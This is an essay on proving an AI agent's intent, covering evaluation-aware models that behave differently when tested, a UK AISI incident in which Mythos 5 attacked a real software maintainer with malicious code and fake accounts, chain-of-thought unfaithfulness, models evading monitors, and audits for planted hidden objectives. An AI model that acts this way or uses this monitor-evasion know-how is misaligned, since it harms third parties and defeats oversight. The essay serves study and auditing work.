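All these methods assume that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what follows if this assumption may be false. He defines an evaluation as a procedure that observes a system in a finite set of interactions. A hypothesis about the system specifies how it would act in every possible interaction, including untested ones. The system may also receive a signal correlated with being evaluated, such as a phrase in its instructions that is typical of tests. It counts as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on that signal, even if it has no concept of a test.

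The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour only in a finite set of interactions, that the possible systems include some that act on the signal, and that at least two of the possible systems behave identically throughout the evaluation and differently outside it. No behavioural test with that procedure can tell those two apart, because both give every possible action the same probability in every tested interaction and so produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities. A pass shows that the system is one of those that comply under test. Only some of those systems comply everywhere, and repeating the same kind of test, however often, does not rule out the rest.

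This conclusion largely follows from assuming that such a pair exists, so its practical importance depends on whether real models can switch their behaviour in this way. Santos-Grueiro built one that can. He fine-tuned a small open model on about 1,500 harmless examples to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced ordinary use. On new prompts with the same announcements, the model gave the intended label every time, so a tester who used only the evaluation announcement would have seen perfect compliance. When he reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 16% of cases and usually gave neither label, so a tester who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

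This demonstration proves that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a model when someone intends it to. Santos-Grueiro infers that a general tendency of training toward simple solutions can't be relied on to prevent this. But his examples taught the switch directly, so they are weak evidence of how often training would create one by accident. He also doesn't argue that tests are useless or that a model that complies is probably deceiving anyone. A model that hides its conduct and one that handles unfamiliar wording badly can look the same in the evaluation, and the theorem doesn't distinguish them, although for the buyer the difference is close to that between a lying agent and a mistaken one.

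Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ, which gives testers something to work on:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any behaviour, and I is the amount of information the agent's observations carry about which setting it is in, if both are equally likely beforehand. If a cue lets the agent guess the setting correctly 55 times in 100, I is about 0.005 (in units based on natural logarithms) and V can be as large as 0.10. An agent that never invented an inspection in tests could then do so in a tenth of its real conversations, in which case the 0.03% bound from ten thousand clean tests would be far too low.

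If the observations carry no information about the setting, the difference must be zero. The dealer could come close to this by checking a random sample of the agent's real conversations against the inspection files, instead of inventing test buyers. The 3/n bound would then apply to the period sampled, as long as nobody changed the model, its instructions or the mix of customers. Examining the model's internal computations is another way to separate the remaining possibilities, but an outside tester usually cannot do this.

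### Models that suspect a test

Several recent models often suspect that they are in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has described finding out whether a model will misbehave as "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do.

In the UK AISI report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs while working. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment evaluation in 45% of its answers. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but a model's silence about a test is still poor evidence that it has not recognised one.

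Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target. They counted how often the models went as far as trying to deliver harmful code to an outsider uninvolved in the challenge. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models stopped in the other runs.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
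|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

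Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 seems to have stopped mainly because the attack was difficult, so it might do worse where an attack is easier. Its 500 clean runs would give an upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate if they were independent, but they were five repetitions of the same 100 scenarios. If repetitions of a scenario always ended the same way, the bound would be 3%.

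The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether the models had become safer or better at recognising tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explains the improvement.

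Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks its victims are simulated may do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be higher than it would be on a real network. But models sometimes suspect a simulation during real work too, and OpenAI has reported a rate of 0.76% in its internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing around it is real.

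### Replaying an incident

Testing how a system will behave differs from investigating what it has already done. In the used-machine case, the buyer has one conversation and wants to know what lay behind it. UK AISI faced a similar question after a security incident in July 2026.

UK AISI gave several models a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model acted without permission against real people and organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept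 it. The maintainer did not, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", meaning a simulated character in the exercise. If this was a sincere mistake, Mythos 5 was in a similar position to someone who fires a gun on a film set believing it is loaded with blanks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the researchers did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Dishonesty normally requires some awareness of the truth, and the replay was a way to look for that awareness.

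Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. During long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. They edited the summary from this point, replacing misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and adding 0 to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program, with no internet access, simulated the outside world. They ran 25 continuations for each of nine levels of clarification. In separate copies of the situation, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

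With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with all 16, it completed, attempted or prepared a harmful act against the maintainer in all 25 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling it not to attack, the number fell to 3 out of 25.

The replay undermines the excuse that the model acted because it thought the maintainer was simulated. If that belief had been the reason, correcting it should have stopped the attack. But the replay doesn't prove that Mythos 5 knew the truth in July, when it had none of the added clarifications. Without them, it usually failed to acknowledge the harm even when asked. The replay is better evidence of indifference than of knowledge, because it shows that the model would have gone ahead whether or not the maintainer was real.

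Even with the clarifications, a correct answer does not prove that an AI system had the fact in mind while acting. A clerk may know a rule when asked about it but never think of it during a busy afternoon. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a rule under which an AI system knows any information it was given while working. Under that rule, Mythos 5 knew in the clarified runs that the maintainer was real. The *Model Penal Code*, however, requires awareness, and a defence lawyer could argue that the separate question created the awareness it was meant to detect. Järviniemi and colleagues asked about the maintainer after each turn of the fully clarified runs, and as the work went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that he was simulated.

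The results also depended on how the question was worded. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models in their main comparison. Six frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm a real person, and the seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answer and conduct. An expert could choose a question to help show that a model had knowledge or lacked it, so a court should want to see results for several questions.

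The explicit ban stopped most runs, while facts about harm stopped none. That pattern suits a model that was trying to finish its task and treated the maintainer as a way to do so, and it would be strange if the model had wanted to hurt him. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, getting the code accepted would be an intended means and the harm to the maintainer a side effect. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the likely motive was completing the task. They found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file in his project for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons they found favoured continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning", but concede that the motive is hard to analyse. The ban may also have worked partly because it made the situation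 look like a test of obedience.

The replay has limits as a forensic method. Mythos 5 received an edited summary of its work rather than the full record, and a program simulated everyone it dealt with. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replay because it too often suspected it was in a simulation. They also classified the results using Opus 5, another Claude model and one of those under investigation. Anthropic and UK AISI shared findings as they worked, although each published its own analysis.

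The machinery buyer's expert could use the same method if the dealer had kept the conversation, the inspection files, the instructions and the exact version of the model. The expert would restore the agent to the moment before it mentioned the inspection, let it reply to the buyer many times, and ask separate copies whether anyone had inspected this machine. An agent that had misread a serial number should give the buyer and the expert the same wrong answer. If it told the buyer that the machine had passed but told the expert that there was no record, a misreading would be an unlikely explanation. To distinguish indifference from deception, the expert would also need the test in which the buyer has already paid.

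Language models usually generate replies partly at random, so the restored agent might invent an inspection in 14 runs out of 25, misread the serial number in six and tell the truth in five. Those figures would describe what the agent tended to do at that moment. But the buyer received only one reply, and the expert could give the court only a probability that it was a lie.

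## Written reasoning and self-reports as evidence of intent

The sales agent may also have left a record of how it arrived at its reply to the buyer. Many current models produce written reasoning, also called chain of thought, before they answer or act. Customers usually don't see this step-by-step text. Suppose the dealer kept it, and it reads: "No inspection on file. Buyer is hesitating. Buyers who hear about an inspection usually go ahead. Say it passed." Or suppose it reads: "Buyer wants reassurance about condition. Mention the inspection and keep the tone friendly." The first trace looks like proof of deceit, while the second looks innocuous.

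When the seller is human, lawyers rarely get evidence like the incriminating trace. The trace was written at the time of the act, before anyone had complained, and it states a purpose outright. An expert can read it in a minute without access to the model's weights. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest treating such text like a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why. An agent's written statement that its action would produce a certain result is good evidence that it knew this, and knowledge can support a finding of intent. They also warn that an agent may be culpable even if it wrote down no guilty thoughts.

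AI safety researchers value written reasoning for much the same reason. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend searching a model's reasoning for "the intent to misbehave". They concede that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that changes in how developers build models could make the method less useful. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

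### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

A trace is good evidence of a motive only if it reflects what led to the reply. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes this precise with a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the written text:

P → C → A

In unfaithful reasoning, the model takes a shortcut from the prompt to the answer (P → A). The written reasoning may look plausible and agree with the answer even though it played no part in producing it. Reasoning is "necessary" if changing it changes the answer, and "complete" if it captures everything in the prompt that mattered to the answer. For the sales agent, the prompt includes the dealer's instructions, the inspection file and the buyer's messages. Its reasoning could be necessary but still incomplete, for instance if changing the reasoning would change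 the reply, but the reasoning left out a sales target without which the agent would have replied differently.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two experiments from 2023 that first raised the problem. Turpin and colleagues showed that models could pick an answer because of a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justified it on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues altered models' written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting errors, and found that the models could still reach the correct answer.

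Researchers often use hints to test newer models, which are trained specifically to reason at length. In the version used by *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a randomly chosen option it had not picked. The researchers count only the cases in which the model switches to B, since the hint probably caused the switch, and check whether the reasoning reflects the hint's influence. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, the models' reasoning disclosed the use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases. It also reports that Young (2026) tested twelve open-weight models and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and that training method predicted the rate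 better than model size did. A court would therefore need a figure for the specific model the dealer used.

Whether a model discloses an influence also depends on what kind it is. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If sales agents behave similarly, they may comment on a suspicious instruction but not mention an ordinary one, such as a monthly target, that affected them just as much.

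*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to measuring faithfulness by counting how often a model mentions a hint. A model can mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning, and its reasoning can be faithful even if it omits a hint that did. Similarly, a student who hears the professor's answer and then finds a sound argument for it has not faked the argument. This is a fair defence of written reasoning as a record of steps, though the paper tested it only on fairly small models. It doesn't help the buyer much, because a deceit claim depends on motive, which the reasoning may leave out.

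The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to standard questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and constructing a different argument for each. Models trained to reason at length did better, but their reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

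A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model depends on it to perform well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases. It also cites evidence that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether they affect what follows. It likewise links the causal role of reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

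The agent could falsely tell the buyer that a machine passed inspection without any written reasoning, because such a simple lie takes very little thought. But an agent that had to keep a false story consistent over twenty messages and several forged documents would probably have to work some of it out in writing, and a court could give that text more weight.

### Models that write less down

Models can also now do more without writing anything down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI technical report, found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without showing their steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes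 for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). These times are estimates, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a wider range, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even at 15 minutes, the model would not need to write anything down to work out that a lie might help a sale.

Models have also gained more control over what their reasoning contains. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and called it good news for monitoring. By December, UK AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It did not estimate how often models omit content in ordinary use. If the dealer had told its agent never to mention missing records in its reasoning, that instruction would be better evidence against the dealer than most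 reasoning traces. In tests, recent models get past monitors more often than earlier ones did. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

Much of this change seems to be a side effect of improving models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control it. Models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text more accurately after pretraining or have certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over it. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, their reasoning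 will become a poorer guide to what they do. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence for the link with pretraining. Sparse written reasoning is therefore not a sign that anyone tried to hide something.

Developers can also train models to reason in ways that are easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, for example because training had compressed it, and all three improved. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI systems.

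The dealer might not have the original text, because some developers give customers only a summary of the reasoning. When UK AISI evaluated Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks, according to The Stack. The raw reasoning was also more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges in documentation quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* that Astra's reasoning contains less "incriminating information" about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. According to LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026), state AI laws do not specify what evidence developers must keep after an incident.

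### What each trace supports

The incriminating trace is stronger evidence of knowledge than of purpose. Even if the written reasoning had no influence on the reply, the words "No inspection on file" show that the agent had that information before it answered the buyer. The dealer's logs can confirm that it had opened the right file. Together, the trace and the logs make a misread serial number an unlikely explanation.

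The stated purpose needs more checking, because the line about hesitating buyers could be a rationalisation or an imitation of sales talk from the training data. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a suitable test in which the factor that was decisive according to the reasoning is changed. Here that factor is the buyer's hesitation, so the expert would rerun the conversation with an eager buyer. If the agent then admits that it has no record, the trace probably gave its real reason. The expert could also replace "Say it passed" with "Tell him there is no record" and let the agent continue. If it still claims that there was an inspection, the written plan was not controlling the reply.

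The innocuous trace fits an agent that misread the file, one that never looked, and one that lied without writing down why. How far it helps the dealer depends on how often the agent discloses its motive when it lies. Suppose the other evidence makes deceit and honest mistake equally likely, and a mistaken agent never writes down a guilty motive. If a lying agent does so in a fraction d of cases, the probability of deceit after an innocuous trace is:

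(1 − d) / (2 − d)

With d at 20%, the top of the range in Yanda Chen's experiment, a trace with no admission lowers the probability of deceit only from 50% to 44%. With d at 90%, it would lower it to 9%. Admitting to using a hint in a quiz differs from admitting to a lie in a sale, so the expert would have to measure d for this agent, using lies already established by other evidence. An incriminating trace would be much stronger evidence, even with d at 20%. If mistaken agents wrote one by chance in 1% of cases, it would raise the probability of deceit from 50% to about 95%.

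The dealer would be much better off with a trace that showed the mistake, such as one quoting an inspection report with the wrong serial number. The expert could then correct the number and see whether the agent changed its reply.

Courts give weight to notes that people make at the time of an event, because memories fade and a later dispute gives people reasons to slant their accounts. A model's written reasoning is also produced at the time. On a hard task it can be better evidence than a note, because it may be part of how the model reached its decision, while a note only describes the decision. But notes are less revealing when the writer expects someone to read them. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

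### Asking the agent afterwards

The buyer could also ask the agent why it mentioned an inspection. The reply would be a self-report, and research gives limited grounds for trusting self-reports. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of its processing estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which didn't match the process they had traced.

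Later that year Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, looked for cases in which a model's report did depend on its internal state. He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model tended to call the word an accident. If Lindsey had also inserted the pattern for that word into the model's earlier processing, it tended to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. Its answer about intention therefore depended partly on its internal state.

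The value of a self-report also depends on which system gives it. If the expert restores the same version of the model with the whole conversation and its reasoning, the model will recompute almost the same internal states as it reads them, and its answer may draw on those states. If the dealer discarded the reasoning, the model has to guess its motive from the transcript, much as a stranger would. If the developer has updated the model since the sale, the buyer is questioning a different model, which may guess well but has no special access to why the earlier one lied.

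Confessions persuade courts largely because people seldom admit to something that will harm them unless it is true. The agent has no money or liberty to lose by confessing. Its training has favoured replies that people like, and an angry buyer may well like an apology, so the agent might say "I'm sorry, I misled you" whether or not that is true. A denial is no more reliable, since developers also train models to describe themselves as honest. The wording of the question also affects the answer, as it did when UK AISI questioned Mythos 5 about the software maintainer.

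People also sometimes confess falsely, and many American courts will not convict on a confession without independent evidence that a crime took place. The expert can measure the risk of a false confession from an AI agent by asking fresh copies of it the same question about a hundred other sales in which the files show that it told the truth. If the copies often apologise for lying in those sales too, the agent's admission about the used machine adds almost nothing to the buyer's case.

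## Inspecting a model's internals and auditing it for hidden aims

Since the agent's own account is weak evidence, the buyer's expert may ask for access to the model's weights. The weights mean little on their own, so inspectors mostly study activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of these numbers for every fragment of text. The expert could rerun the model on the text of the sale, up to the point where the agent wrote "It passed inspection", and record the activations, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

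### Probes

A linear probe is the simplest tool for this. The inspector collects examples in which the model was honest and examples in which it was deceptive, and records the activations h at one layer. A fitting procedure then finds weights w and a constant b that make the following score high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones:

s = w·h + b

The inspector chooses a threshold and treats any new text that scores above it as a sign of deception.

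Researchers often grade a probe by the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites probes that reached 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from their training examples. It also cites an average of 0.376 across four models on material outside the probes' training domain. Reversing those probes' scores would raise the average to 0.624, so the scores still carry information about deception, and the low average need not mean that the models had learned to hide what they knew.

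A probe can also score well and still miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification scored 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught only 18.9%. Even 2% may be too high for long conversations. At that rate, if errors are independent, an inspector who flags a conversation whenever any turn crosses the threshold would flag about a third of honest twenty-turn conversations.

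The agent runs in that test came from Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. The probe therefore worked on a model that was only reading about deception. This is fine for flagging suspicious transcripts, but a strong deception signal is poor evidence of an intention to deceive. If the machinery buyer had written "the last dealer lied to me about an inspection", a probe might have signalled deception while the agent was answering honestly.

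A probe may also detect something other than what its name suggests. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes probes that seemed to distinguish types of reasoning but were detecting differences in task format. If all the expert's deceptive examples involved hesitant buyers, the probe might detect hesitation rather than deception. The expert would need honest conversations with hesitant buyers, and deceptive ones with eager buyers, to rule this out.

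### Features and steering

An inspector who builds a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by breaking activity down into parts that nobody specified. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, models are thought to represent more concepts than they have numbers in each list, so the concepts overlap and each number plays a part in many of them. The autoencoder learns a large stock of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation from just a few:

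h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with almost every a equal to zero

Each direction is called a feature, and *a* is its strength at that moment. Inspectors, or another language model, name a feature by looking at passages where it is strong. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists features named "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

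A feature's name does not show why the feature is active. A feature called "strategic manipulation" might be active because the agent is about to manipulate the buyer, or because the dealer has instructed it never to manipulate anyone. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, add that features can differ from one training run to the next and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. Two opposing experts could therefore each train an autoencoder on the same agent and bring different lists of features to court. The paper also warns of "explanation theater", meaning compelling stories that fail under scrutiny.

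Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. The inspector records activations for pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest answer, and takes the average difference v. While the model writes, the inspector adds a multiple of v to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

Suppose the agent stops claiming that an inspection took place when the expert adds an honesty direction, but keeps claiming it when the expert adds a random direction of the same size. This shows that the honesty direction influences the claim, which a probe alone could not have shown. It doesn't show that a lack of honesty caused the original claim, since strong enough steering could also make a mistaken agent more cautious. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that models steered toward honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have. A court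 would have good reason to treat such an admission like a coerced confession.

### Descriptions in words

Inspectors can also have a second model describe the activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a language model whose prompt can include another model's activations and a question about them in plain English. It learns from questions with known answers, such as what text came next or what instructions the other model had received. The buyer's expert could give it the activations from just before the agent's reply and ask whether the file contained an inspection.

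The oracle doesn't give a measure of confidence with its answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating that confidence, using models that had learned a secret word. When the auditor could list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one worked best. This method would suit a lawsuit, where the parties will usually have narrowed the possible explanations to a few.

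A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in text without being given a question about them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two adapted copies of the inspected model. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before the model reached the rhyme.

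A description can support a good reconstruction and still contain false details. Anthropic found a description that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) illustrates the problem with a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted in March 2002. A description might say only that "an award ceremony was held", or confidently name the wrong host.

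More training does not reliably fix this. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims about the input does not fall as training continues. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also gained unsupported details, and proposed a training method that slows the growth of those details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by other means, but found that long training could worsen results on some of their tests. One of their tests checks whether the descriptions reveal a silent fabrication, which is close to what the buyer alleges.

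The expert can use the transcript to catch an invented phrase but not an invented motive. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the describing model starts from the same base model as the inspected one and shares its assumptions. A description such as "planning to reassure the buyer with a false claim" might therefore reflect the agent's activations, or only a language model's assumptions about salespeople. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by independent methods before fully trusting them.

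### Finding aims that researchers planted

Researchers can measure how well these tools work if they already know what a model is hiding. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and another tries to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, even where the scoring was mistaken. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all identified the aim, using methods that included inspecting features. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not identify it.

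The successful teams also had the training data, so inspecting the model's internals may not explain this result on its own. Anthropic later explained that tools for inspecting internals had helped in its earlier experiments by leading auditors back to that data. It therefore ran the game without the data, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive that made it put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips. Auditors with natural language autoencoders found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without them. This is a large improvement, but they still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts.

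AuditBench tests many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, for a total of 56. The behaviours include inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Asking a model directly does not reveal its planted behaviour. The four versions of each behaviour differ in whether the researchers planted it with documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and in how strongly the model resists questioning.

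The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and write the model's instructions. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. After producing about 25,000 tokens (fragments of text), it had to submit ten guesses. Another language model counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

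| What the investigator had | Access to internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many varied texts | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write many users' messages | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the first words of many replies | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

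To use the best tool, the investigator had to make the model continue raw text outside any conversation. This did not involve the model's internals, but the buyer could not do it through the chat window on the dealer's website. Experts for both sides would need the developer or the dealer to give them this kind of access.

Internal tools helped with some models. Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour in some models with documents and in others with conversations, and some models resisted questioning more strongly than others. Among the less resistant models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. On the more resistant models of both kinds, the tools lowered success by nearly four percentage points. Success was lowest on the most resistant models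 trained on conversations, where it averaged 22.2% across tools and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

Internal tools had some clear successes that the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with features and in 14 with an activation oracle. However, two tools that needed no internal access did slightly better, with 15 each. None of the internal tools helped with the favouritism toward Anthropic's researchers.

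Investigators also had ten guesses, so an investigator could succeed with nine of them wrong. A court would not let the buyer's expert do that. Every model in the benchmark had been given a hidden behaviour, so the success rates show how often investigators missed a planted behaviour, but not how often they would report one in a model that had none.

### From a clue to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. This happened partly because investigators did not use the tools they had. One tool let them make the model continue raw text, but they had to write the openings themselves, and in two-thirds of runs they never used it. The helper improved results largely by doing this work for them.

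Other tools distracted investigators. Some received summaries of tests by Petri, a program in which one AI model stages scenarios for another. These investigators questioned the model they were investigating about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours. They more often noticed a model that deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone), but less often noticed one that withheld information to protect animals (37, compared with 60).

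Sometimes investigators saw the right clue but didn't know how to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its solutions. One of its active features represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for the cheating.

The gap may narrow as investigators improve, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. The buyer's expert also has an easier task in one respect, because the buyer's complaint already supplies a hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than checking it.

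An audit's result can depend on what the auditor has read, even when the hypothesis is clear. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking on impossible coding tasks. They sometimes gave the auditing model a real codebase for inspiration, or transcripts of the target model in a related test. A panel of other models scored the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. Each score below is the average of 20 audits of xAI's Grok 4.5.

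| Auditing model | No extra material | Real codebase | Transcripts of earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

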